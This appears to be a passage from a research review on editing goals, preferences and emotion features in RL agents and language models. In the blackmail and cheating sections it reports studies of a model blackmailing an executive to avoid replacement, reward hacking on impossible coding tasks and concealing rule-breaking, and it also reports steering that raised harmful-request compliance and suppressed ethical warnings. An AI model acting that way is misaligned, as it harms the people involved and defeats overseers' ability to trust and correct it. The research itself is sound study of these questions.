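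The team replied that one way to retarget the mouse's cheese-seeking, as they saw it, was to change where it thinks the cheese is. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place that normally coincides with the cheese. They argued that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that don't look like motivations on their own. Another reply was that each channel seems to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so the channels aren't interchangeable records of one fact. For example, editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects only certain parts of the maze.

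The commenter agreed that motivations reduce to simple parts, but doubted that anyone could control a cleverer agent by editing its beliefs. If an agent had complicated plans, the commenter argued, nobody could work out which false belief would make it pet all the cats in its environment. The team didn't think retargeting would be practical for very advanced AI either, and were more interested in learning how training produces motivations.

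Their other experiments mostly support the commenter's reading. They made a "cheese vector" from the difference in the network's activations between the same maze with and without cheese. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector had no effect. These results fit a vector that means "there is cheese at this spot", which would work only near that spot and would add nothing when the mouse can already see the cheese. A vector for wanting cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was, and adding it should have made the mouse keener.

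The team made a second vector from two versions of a maze, one of them altered so that a path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding the vector drew the mouse to the extreme corner, and Mini and colleagues suggested that it raises the priority of going there. This could be a change in what the mouse values, but the mazes had different walls, so the vector might instead signal to later layers that a path exists. Subtracting it didn't make the mouse avoid the corner. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both changes.

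Both sides can be right about the word "motivation", but the difference matters for Wentworth's proposal. These edits can change where the mouse looks for cheese, but nobody has used them to make it look for anything else.

### The Craftax agent

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a direct attempt at retargeting in a richer world, Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps. It was rewarded for many different achievements, most of which have prerequisites. For instance, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The author hoped that such a game would produce an agent that plans for subgoals and can apply the same skills to many goals.

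The author first looked for the agent's current goal in its activations. Linear probes predicted which achievement the agent would complete next, which items it would gather and craft next, and which square it would interact with next. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, because what the agent can see and what it is carrying usually make the next step obvious. Steering with the probes' vectors didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

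The author concluded that the agent doesn't seem to represent explicit goals. The probes' failure to beat the baseline isn't enough to establish that. The failure to steer the agent is better evidence, although these vectors might just have been the wrong ones.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, found one way a steering vector can fail. They trained a small network to cross a grid by an upper or a lower route, then tried to make it prefer the upper one. They steered it with the difference between its mean activations on upper-route and lower-route runs, but its chance of taking the upper route was 41%, compared with 43% without steering. The network has no memory, so its activations at the fork are the same whichever route it is about to take. The difference there is zero, so the vector can only reflect places the agent reaches after it has chosen.

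Their own method asks which change to the activations would make the successful moves more likely:

v = E[(G − b)∇ₕ log π(a | o)]

Here π(a | o) is the probability of move a given observation o, G is a score for how well the run went from that move on, and b is a baseline score. The symbol ∇ₕ gives the direction of change in h that raises that probability fastest. Adding this vector raised the chance of the upper route to 82%, and retraining the weights raised it to 86%. The Craftax agent does have a memory, so the same explanation may not apply to it. The experiment doesn't show a change of goal, because Poupart and colleagues' vector also works by making certain moves more likely, and both routes lead to the same place.

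Since editing the Craftax agent's activations had failed, the author turned to its weights. The method had three steps:

1. Retrain a copy of the agent with a new reward, such as a reward only for killing cows, while penalising changes to the weights.
2. Find the weights that changed most.
3. Copy only those weights into the original agent and measure how well it does under the new reward.

The author tried 12 rewards for hunting four kinds of creature, making torches or arrows, gathering four materials, and placing stone on water or lava. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough to make the original agent do as well as the retrained one.

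The weights that mattered were fairly specific to each goal. Five retraining runs with the same reward changed many of the same weights, while random selections of the same size would have shared almost none. Related goals, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, shared more weights than unrelated ones. When the author copied the weights for two goals at once, averaging any that appeared in both sets, the agent mostly pursued both goals.

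The author was cautious about calling this a successful retargeting. If the agent had a general planner with a place for its current goal, we would expect the same few weights to control what went there, but each goal had its own set. The goals were also things the agent already did in normal play, either for reward or as steps toward something else. The new weights might therefore only strengthen existing reflexes. An agent that already mines coal when it sees some would do so more readily, much as if one shard had been strengthened. This would also explain why two sets of weights could work together.

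Making a torch takes several steps, which the agent could complete either by planning or through a chain of reflexes. The author called the evidence inconclusive. A more informative test would be to block the agent's path to the coal with an obstacle it had never met.

The small number of weights is also less surprising because the retraining encouraged small edits by penalising changes. The method still requires training, since the weights for a new goal come from a copy that has already learned to pursue it. The author suggested that language models might be easier to retarget, because they are trained on so much text that they may already have learned goals related to almost anything a developer could want.

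### Agents that receive a goal as an input

Some agents are designed to take a goal as an input. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy π(a | s, g) chooses an action a based on both the situation s and a goal g, such as a position to reach. A developer can change the goal by supplying a different g. Researchers want to know how the agent uses the goal.

An agent may hardly use its goal when choosing actions. *EVOKE* (2026) notes that if training shows each situation with only one goal, an agent can learn to associate the situation with a habitual action. In its example, an agent at the checkout page of an online shop should place the order if its goal is to buy now and go back to the cart if its goal is to revise the selection. The paper proposes training that keeps the situation fixed and swaps the goal, so that the agent has to use its goal to choose correctly.

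Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, edited the representations that one such agent compares with its goal. The agent learns a vector ψ(s) for each situation and a vector φ(s, a) for each action in it, all of length 1. It prefers actions with a high value of

φ(s, a)·ψ(g)

Training moves φ(s, a) closer to the vectors of the situations that action a tends to lead to. The agent therefore prefers actions that lead to situations whose vectors resemble the goal's, and this resemblance works like an internal reward.

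In a maze with four rooms, Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of floor the same vector as the goal. The agent visited the patch far more often, and it frequently detoured through it even when it went on to reach the real goal. They also gave every position in one room the vector −ψ(g). The agent avoided that room and found other ways to the goal. It also avoided the room during training, so it had a chance to learn those other routes. A developer editing a finished agent couldn't count on that.

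The experiments come closer to changing a value than the maze-network edits did, but the evidence is ambiguous. Bastankhah and colleagues suggest that the resemblance can represent the agent's beliefs about where the goal is. If so, the agent mistook the patch for the goal. The avoided room is harder to explain that way. Under their theory, places the agent has searched without success should end up with a resemblance of about 0, but this room had −1, lower than a belief that the goal isn't there would require.

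*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) studies OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights that turns written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. OpenVLA is much larger than the other agents in this section, but the researchers used a simple setting in which ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction determines which task the robot should do. They tried to make the robot do a different task from the one in its instruction.

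| Edit | Layers | Attempts redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector added at the instruction's tokens | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed vectors, or one patch before the first action | 12 to 20 | 0 of 158 |
| Patch at every action token | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Patch at every action token | 24 | 15 of 18 |

Patching showed that the layer matters because information about the instruction moves between tokens. At layer 8, the robot's first action token depends almost entirely on the instruction's tokens, but by layer 16 most of that information has moved to the last token of the prompt. OpenVLA writes each movement as several tokens, one per dimension. Patching the last prompt token at layer 16 changed the first of these almost completely but barely changed the others, because the later tokens could still draw on the unedited instruction. Someone who edited only the middle layers might have concluded that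 the goal couldn't be changed. Most of the tests used 18 attempts on three pairs of tasks, so the success rates are rough.

The edit may have changed something closer to the name of a task than to a goal. When Srivastava and Aqlan told the robot not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 79% of attempts, about as often as it completed a task it was told to do. A probe for the robot's goal also gave similar readings for "do X" and "do not X". The vector came from the model's own activations under another of the ten instructions, so the experiment shows only that the edit can switch the robot between tasks it has already learned.

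An edit can also change a robot's movements without giving it the intended goal. *ManipScope* (2026) replaced a robot policy's internal representation of the near future with one from a run with a different instruction. This changed the commands to the robot's joints by about a third as much as changing the instruction itself did. But it shifted the commanded movement towards the other instruction's target by only 0.56 mm, with an uncertainty range that included zero, compared with 2.53 mm when the instruction was changed.

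## Features that encode what a language model prefers

A robot model like OpenVLA only has to represent which task an instruction names in order to follow it. A language model that chooses between two tasks may also represent how good each one is. An evaluative representation encodes how favourable an option is to the model in its current context, rather than what the option is like. In an example from Gilg and colleagues, a model might represent ice cream as cold, which is a description, or as good, which is an evaluation. Byrnes's plan to attach a high value to a chosen concept requires an evaluative representation.

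Models' choices give some reason to expect that they have features encoding what they prefer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had them work on whichever they chose. The models tended to prefer explaining a concept to recommending a product. They also chose the shorter version of a job more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. But these patterns in behaviour may not correspond to any internal feature that researchers could find and edit.

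### From choices to a preference vector

Gilg and colleagues looked for such a component in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition maths and requests for harmful material. They showed the model two tasks at a time, in random order, and had it choose which one to complete. Then they fitted a utility score μ to each task, so that the gaps between scores predict the choices. In simplified form:

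P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 into 84% and a gap of 2 into 98%.

Suppose a model chooses a poem over an algebra problem in 84 of 100 trials, and the algebra problem over a scam email in 84 of 100. Scores of 2 for the poem, 1 for the algebra problem and 0 for the email fit both results. They also predict that the poem will beat the email 98 times in 100. If the poem won only 70 times, no scores would match all three results, and the fitting procedure would pick the scores that make the observed choices most likely overall. Scores for 6,000 tasks give a prediction for each of the about 18 million possible pairs.

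These scores summarise behaviour, like those that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents. To find out whether the model represents anything similar, Gilg and colleagues showed it each task on its own and recorded its activations x at the token that ends the user's turn. They trained a linear probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict the scores:

μ̂ = w·x + b

They call w the preference vector. If the method works, w·x should be higher for the poem than for the scam email even when the model sees each one alone.

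### Evaluation or description?

The probe predicted the scores of new tasks well, even on unfamiliar topics, and did better than a probe trained on a text encoder's output. But it could still be detecting what a task is like rather than how much the model prefers it. The models usually avoid harmful tasks, for instance, so a probe that detected only harm would predict many of their choices. A better test is to change what a model prefers while keeping the task the same.

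Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe was just detecting harm by telling Gemma to play an evil character who enjoys causing harm. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic and added a reply that did what the user asked. Without the character, the probe's score at the end of the reply was 4.52 lower for the harmful requests than for the harmless ones. With the character, it was 1.15 higher. If the probe were just detecting harm, the difference should have had the same sign in both cases. The probe trained on the text encoder's output did score the harmful requests lower both times, by 3.23 without the character and by 1.01 with it.

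However, the gap clearly changed sign only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe at the end of the reply. In Gemma at the end of the user's request, and in Qwen at both positions, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign.

Smaller changes to the models' preferences produced more consistent evidence. When a model was told in its prompt that it adored or hated cheese, the changes in the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks had a correlation of about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. The correlation was 0.88 for tasks that set two preferences against each other, such as a maths problem about cheese for a model told that it loved cheese and found maths tedious. These instructions don't determine what the model should choose, so the probe must be detecting more than the instructions.

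In another test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography in the prompt so that the character loved or hated something. Among 50 tasks, the one that matched the sentence had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. A purely descriptive probe would be unlikely to produce this result, because the task's wording stayed the same.

The probe also scores true statements higher than false ones, although its training data contained only choices between tasks. In Gemma, this pattern reversed when the prompt described a compulsive liar. The reversal is weaker evidence of evaluation, because the text encoder's probe also reversed under a similar instruction.

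### Using the vector to change a choice

All of this could be true of a vector that only records preferences, so Gilg and colleagues tested whether the vector also affects them. They showed Gemma two tasks, then added the vector to the layer 23 activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's, changing the activations by up to 6% of their usual length. Across 150 pairs, the probability of choosing a task went from about 0.01 with the strongest push against it to about 0.99 with the strongest push towards it, while random vectors had no effect. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, had found only a weak effect from steering, so the size of the effect evidently depends a great deal on the method.

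Part of the effect comes from pushing one option up and the other down. In the example, raising the scam email's score by 1.5 and lowering the poem's by 1.5 would put the email ahead by 1. Raising only the email's score would leave the poem ahead by 0.5. When Gilg and colleagues steered just one of the two tasks, the effect was about half as large. With two harmless tasks, pushing one down was enough to make Gemma choose the other, but pushing one up had little effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most ordinary tasks about as highly as it can.

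The vector seems to act before the model has made its choice. Steering worked best between layers 17 and 26, and the choice seems to be stored later, in layers 28 to 34, at the token that ends the user's turn. Replacing the activations there with those from a prompt that listed the same tasks in the opposite order changed Gemma's choice in 57% of cases. In a smaller test, the figure was 84% with the same tasks and 31% when the prompt receiving the activations contained two unrelated tasks. The activations therefore partly encode the position of the chosen task, such as "the second option", along with some information about which task the model preferred.

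The choice doesn't depend on this one vector, though. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, Gemma made the same choice 98–99% of the time, even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing a random direction changed more choices, up to a quarter of them at some layers. The researchers think the choice draws on many other directions. They also consider that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, but the effect of removing random directions is evidence against that. In Qwen, the vector predicted preferences even better than in Gemma but hardly changed choices, which is a common problem with features that can be read from a model's activations.

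A bigger gap between this result and Wentworth's proposal is that the researchers choose which option to favour each time, by adding the vector at that option's tokens, so Gemma doesn't acquire a lasting preference for scam emails. To give it one, an editor would have to connect the concept of a scam email to the vector, so that the model computed a high score for such emails wherever they came up. Byrnes described roughly this edit, but Gilg and colleagues didn't attempt it. Gemma also only picks a task and does it, so the experiment can't show whether it would work around an obstacle to get a task it had come to prefer.

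Editing how a model evaluates one detail can affect its whole reply. In an experiment that went beyond choices between two tasks, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma long business requests that contained an ethical problem, such as a finance chief's email tipping off a friend about a secret acquisition. Adding the vector to the words that described the problem suppressed Gemma's usual warning. When the researchers subtracted the vector from the corresponding words in a harmless version, Gemma invented an ethical problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they subtracted it elsewhere in the prompt.

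### Good by whose standards?

The preference vector came from Gemma's default character, a helpful assistant, but it also worked for other characters. The assistant's and the evil character's scores had a correlation of −0.15, so a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should correlate negatively with the evil character's. Instead, the assistant's probe predicted the evil character's preferences with a correlation of 0.24. Steering with the vector also changed the choices of all six characters the researchers tested, moving the average probability of choosing a task from about 0.05 to 0.95.

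In open-ended conversation, adding the vector raised the evil character's average rating for evilness from 3.1 to 4.9, while the assistant's stayed at about 1 however strongly the researchers steered. The vector seems to represent something like "good by the current character's standards". An editor could use it to make an option more attractive, but it doesn't determine what those standards are. Even without an evil character, adding it everywhere raised the assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, perhaps because it made every request seem worth doing.

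Further training may leave the vector out of date. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the original probe's predictions had a correlation of −0.10 with the new model's preferences. But in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe from the ordinary model beat its baseline on all eleven fine-tuned characters. Anyone who had connected a concept to the vector would still need to check the connection after each round of training.

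### Neurons that predict success

In reinforcement learning terms, the value of a language model's state partway through a maths problem is the probability that its final answer will be right. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small nonlinear probe to predict this value from the model's activations. They then removed the probe's inputs group by group, starting with those it relied on least. The probe did about as well with under 1% of its inputs, which they named "value neurons". Each of these neurons is one coordinate of the model's internal state.

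They found a second group by looking at how the prospects change as the model writes:

δ = γV(after a paragraph) − V(before it)

If the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and γ is 1, then δ is 0.4. Xu and colleagues called the neurons that predict δ "dopamine neurons" because dopamine neurons in animals respond to similar differences between expected and actual reward. In one example, such a neuron's activation rose when the model found the key step of a solution, and in another it dropped when the model made a logical mistake.

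To test whether the value neurons matter, the researchers set them to zero in one early layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers they tried. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. Zeroing the value neurons in the second layer also lowered scores on two other reasoning tests but had little effect on recalling facts, as the table shows.

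| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (facts) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (facts) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The model's reasoning clearly depends on these neurons, but perhaps not because they encode value. Xu and colleagues caution that some may simply be coordinates with unusually large activations, which many computations depend on. Solving a maths problem also takes far more steps than recalling a fact, so general damage to the model would have more chances to spoil the answer. Before the model started writing, the value neurons predicted its success only moderately better than the length of the question did, with an average AUROC of 0.67 against 0.62, and in one of the four models length was the better predictor.

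The dopamine neurons were useful for guiding a search. A program had the model write four versions of each paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted δ. This gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on maths problems, compared with 66.1% for picking paragraphs at random. The experiment shows that the neurons record progress. It doesn't show whether the model itself uses that record to decide what to write, because the program chose the paragraphs. Even if the model does use it, expecting to succeed differs from wanting to, since a chess player can want to win while knowing she is losing.

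### Hidden valence

An animal that has felt good in one place and bad in another will usually go back to the first. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) adapted a test of this behavior for language models. They made a vector for valence, which is how good or bad a state is, by subtracting a model's average activations on passages about states such as distress and dread from its average activations on passages about states such as contentment and relief. Other researchers have changed models' preferences with vectors for individual emotions.

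In each session, the model visited two zones with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. Berg and Kaiser added the vector only during visits to one zone. They then stopped steering and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. Positive steering made it more likely to choose the steered zone, and negative steering made it less likely.

The obvious explanation is that steering made the model write nicer or nastier things about the zone, and that these descriptions then influenced its choice. To rule this out, the researchers had the model write all its descriptions without steering. Then they ran the finished text through the model again, adding the vector only while it processed the passages about one zone. A transformer stores some of what its attention heads compute for each token in a memory called the KV cache, which later tokens draw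 on. At the moment of choice, the visible text was therefore the same in every condition and nothing was steering the model. Only the stored numbers differed. The effect is the change in

m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

so a model that went from even odds to two to one in favour of the steered zone would show an effect of about 0.69.

The effect grew with steering strength in five of seven models. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, where the preference vector had worked well. In the other five, vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as indoor and outdoor, had smaller effects. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so steering hadn't simply made one name more likely as an answer.

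This is good evidence that the stored activations influence the choice. But they seem to record something about the zone rather than a state of the model. In tests on three models, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that someone called Maya made them. Steering during Maya's visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits. It also affected which zone the model expected a third person, who had visited neither, to choose.

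Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of training. The effect was nearly absent after the first stage, when the model had only learned to predict text. It appeared mostly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The valence vector itself hardly changed between stages. Training therefore seems to have connected an existing representation to the model's choices. Wentworth's third step would involve making this kind of connection by hand, but Berg and Kaiser haven't identified a circuit that carries it.

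Finally, they gave OLMo a tool that cancelled an unexplained "adjustment" to its internals. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and 7% with random vectors. Here the model could read what it had written while steered, so it may have been reacting to the gloomy text rather than to the change in its internals. It didn't turn on positive steering significantly more often than an unsteered model did.

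*The Pain Axis* (2026) reports a related experiment in which models steered along a "pain" direction could press a button for relief. A re-test, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), found that the order of the options strongly affected the results. In one test where relief meant deleting files, the steered model deleted them in 67.3% of trials when the prompt described the relief button first, and in 9.4% when it came second. Without pain steering, the model never deleted them. In further tests, models chose between a harmful button that offered no relief and one that turned on a lamp. Pain steering still led to more harmful choices than steering towards sadness did. Pain steering clearly affects what the models choose, but a search for relief can't explain the harmful choices in these further tests.

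### Money and numbers

Economists infer people's preferences from their choices, and language models allow a more direct measurement. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the scores from which a model picks its next token already have the form of a standard economic model of choice:

log(P_A / P_B) = (u_A − u_B) / τ

Here u_A and u_B are the scores for answering "A" and "B", and τ is a setting that controls randomness. The researchers used these scores for open models and repeated choices for closed ones, and found that all twelve models they tested were averse to financial risk. But any model that picks tokens this way has such scores, whatever produces them. The scores also changed when an investment moved to a different place in the list, though a stable evaluation of the investment shouldn't depend on its position. Finding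 out what produces the scores requires edits earlier in the network.

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited features that affect how much Llama-3.1-8B gives away in the Dictator Game, where it divides 100 units of money between itself and a stranger. The model gave away 49.1% on average when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that differed between the two cases. With the generous prompt, setting 328 of these features to their values from the selfish prompt cut donations by 10.3 percentage points, over a third of the difference between the prompts. Changing an equal number of randomly chosen features from the rest of the set cut donations by 0.6 points.

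A vector built from these features also changed the model's choices in other games. In the Trust Game, where a player invests money that a partner may not repay, adding the vector raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2% of the player's money, and subtracting it lowered the average to 2.8%. But "altruism" may be the wrong name for these features. In the Ultimatum Game, where a player can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing, adding the vector made the model demand more before it would accept, whereas someone who simply cared more about the other player would demand less. A preference for equal shares fits the results better, as does a tendency to name amounts close to half.

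In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) changed how Qwen3-32B weighs the present against the future. They computed a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations on short-term and long-term answers to planning questions, then asked the model whether a user should accept some money now or more later. Without steering, the later sum had to be 2.67 times as large as the immediate one for the model to favor waiting, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years. Strong steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. Random vectors had smaller and less consistent effects.

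The vector's transfer from planning questions to sums of money suggests that it represents something fairly general, though Mráz and Shenk note that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract. The strongest edits were about 36–63% as long as the normal activations, far larger than those Gilg and colleagues used. The model was also asked to advise a user, so the vector may have changed what the model thinks is good advice without changing its own preferences.

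Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, had less success with risk. People often gamble differently after a loss on paper than after one they have realized. In Gemma 3 4B, a vector distinguished descriptions of the two situations, including new descriptions. But steering with it hardly affected the model's bets, which could range from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The average bet rose by between 7 and 15 francs whichever way they steered, and the median change was zero. In this task, the model appears to represent the distinction without using that representation to choose its bets.

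Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied an even simpler preference. When they asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 40, it answered 17 in 2% of replies. Setting a single neuron to zero raised this to 77%. Zeroing any of 100 other neurons raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.3 percentage points. In another case, the answer changed from 17 to 15 when they increased the same neuron's activation just before the model answered. Both answers start with 1, and the researchers ended the edit before the model processed that digit, so the edit must have influenced the second digit through stored activations, much as in the valence experiment.

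The neuron affects the choice, but Huang and Liu say they haven't explained where the model's natural preference for certain numbers comes from. Their task also can't show whether the model prefers 17 or just has a habit of writing it, because nothing else depends on the answer. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to attach consequences to the numbers and then change those consequences, as in the test with coffee and tea.

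## Emotion and character features that change conduct

Editing features that represent emotions or kinds of character can change whether a model blackmails someone, cheats on a programming task or helps with a harmful request. None of these features specifies an outcome for the model to bring about.

### Emotion vectors from stories

The main study of emotions is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels each one, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. Each emotion's vector is the average for its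 stories minus the average over all the emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction.

The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To clean them, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the directions p₁, p₂ and so on that accounted for half of the variation there. They removed these from each vector v:

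v′ = v − (v·p₁)p₁ − (v·p₂)p₂ − …

For example, if angry stories happened to contain more dialogue, this step would remove most of that difference, as long as neutral texts also varied in how much dialogue they had. It can't remove a confound that appears only in emotional text. The main findings were similar without this step.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In a prompt where a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, changing only the number for the dose, from safe to life-threatening, made the "afraid" vector more active and the "calm" vector less active.

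The 171 vectors differ most along a direction that correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports similar peak correlations in two small open models, 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. In Gemma the pattern was strongest in early layers and then faded, while in Apertus it appeared only in the second half of the network, so an editor can't assume that the same depth will work in every model. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this pattern surprising, because a simple comparison of word meanings might produce it too. Steering provides better evidence that the vectors matter.

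### The preference test

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud the elderly. They asked Claude which activity it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used for chess players. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

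They then asked about each activity separately and measured how active the emotion vectors were at the words describing it. Activity along "blissful" correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activity along "hostile" at −0.74. To test for causation, they added an emotion vector at the words describing half the activities and left the other half unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would now win about 77% with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

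The researchers repeated this with 35 emotions. The better a vector's activity predicted preference, the more adding that vector changed preference in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.85. The added vectors were large, at half the typical length of the activations, compared with at most 6% for the preference vector in Gemma. But their size alone wouldn't explain why some emotions raised the scores and others lowered them. Claude only stated its preferences and didn't have to carry out the activities.

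### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes how the vectors changed the model's behavior. In one test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across scenarios like this one, but the released model rarely does.

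The "desperate" vector became more active as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and chose blackmail. Adding the vector made blackmail more common, and adding "calm" made it less common. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports a blackmail rate of 72% when "desperate" was raised and "calm" suppressed, and 0% when the opposite was done. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports the same rates but attributes the 72% to "desperate" alone and the 0% to "calm" alone.

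The other test used programming tasks that could not be completed honestly. In one, Claude had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. It found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for such lists. This is reward hacking, scoring well without doing the intended task. The "desperate" vector's activation rose with each failed attempt and fell once the shortcut passed the tests. Again, adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

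Subtracting the "calm" feature made the model cheat, with capitalised outbursts and open remarks about the cheating. Adding the "desperate" feature increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical and showed no sign of the edit.

### Motivations, or conditions that change how motivations act?

The "desperate" vector doesn't specify what the model is desperate for. The scenario supplied that in the blackmail test, and the task supplied it in the programming test. The vectors are also local, meaning they track whichever emotion matters to the current passage. The "desperate" vector was active when Claude read the executive's pleas to keep the affair quiet, and became active again when Claude wrote as Alex. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activation that stores the assistant's own emotion, although the model can still keep track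 of it by attending to earlier tokens.

An emotion might still change how strongly existing motivations act. Suppose a model's motivation to avoid replacement adds 2 to the log-odds of blackmail and its reluctance to harm people subtracts 3.27. The total is −1.27, which gives a 22% chance of blackmail. Either cutting the reluctance to about a third of its strength or roughly doubling the motivation to avoid replacement would raise that chance to 72%, so we can't tell from the blackmail rate alone which one changed.

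Other results from the study also suggest that the model's restraint weakened. Subtracting the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common too, which fits with nervousness having held the model back. Moderate "anger" also increased blackmail, but strong "anger" led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A stronger drive to avoid replacement shouldn't make the model give up that leverage. Strong anger may have made the model worse at looking ahead, or given it a new aim of punishing the executive.

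The programming tasks had no honest solution, so they couldn't show whether the "desperate" feature strengthens the model's aim of completing the task properly or weakens its restraint on cheating. A clearer test would offer the steered model a slow but honest solution. The model should take that solution in the first case, but might still take the shortcut in the second.

In the preference test, however, the researchers added the vectors only at the words for particular activities, where "blissful" worked like a favourable evaluation of an option. The same vector may therefore act as an evaluation when added to one option and as a general condition otherwise. Neither role amounts to giving the model a new goal. The effects of "desperate" and "calm" on blackmail are better described as those of a general condition.

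Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, doubts that the vectors represent emotions. They may instead track the kind of situation the model is in, such as having few options left. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors made from emotional stories would partly capture them. Peiris draws on Anthropic's published test results for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model, positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them, whereas in the reward-hacking tests a negative emotion went with misconduct. A vector for perfectionism, a character trait, had much the same effect as one for paranoia. Peiris argues that both made the model treat its situation as one that calls for care.

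Peiris objects that the emotional account can be made to fit any result by naming another emotion, but "situation" is at least as flexible. Peiris also proposes a test that could separate the two accounts. For episodes in which Mythos Preview hid its rule-breaking, Anthropic reported which sparse autoencoder features were active, but not whether the emotion vectors were. If the emotion vectors stay flat in these episodes while features for concealment are active, then controlling emotions would miss some of the most serious misconduct. The destructive-action results already show that making a model more cheerful doesn't make it safer in general.

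### The view from affective science

Goldenberg and Gross, psychologists who study emotion, accept that a model needs neither a body nor conscious feelings to have emotions, but they look for two functions: interpreting situations flexibly and reorganising how the whole system works. When a person is frightened, for example, their attention narrows, they decide faster and their body prepares to act, and these changes last for a while.

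They find mixed evidence for the first function. Claude detects what is emotionally significant in a conversation, but it represents each emotion with a fixed vector, whereas in the human brain the same emotion produces different patterns of activity in different people and circumstances. They think the vectors are better described as representations of what emotion words mean. On the second function, they argue that the emotion vectors change Claude's output as any other feature of the context does, without reorganising its processing.

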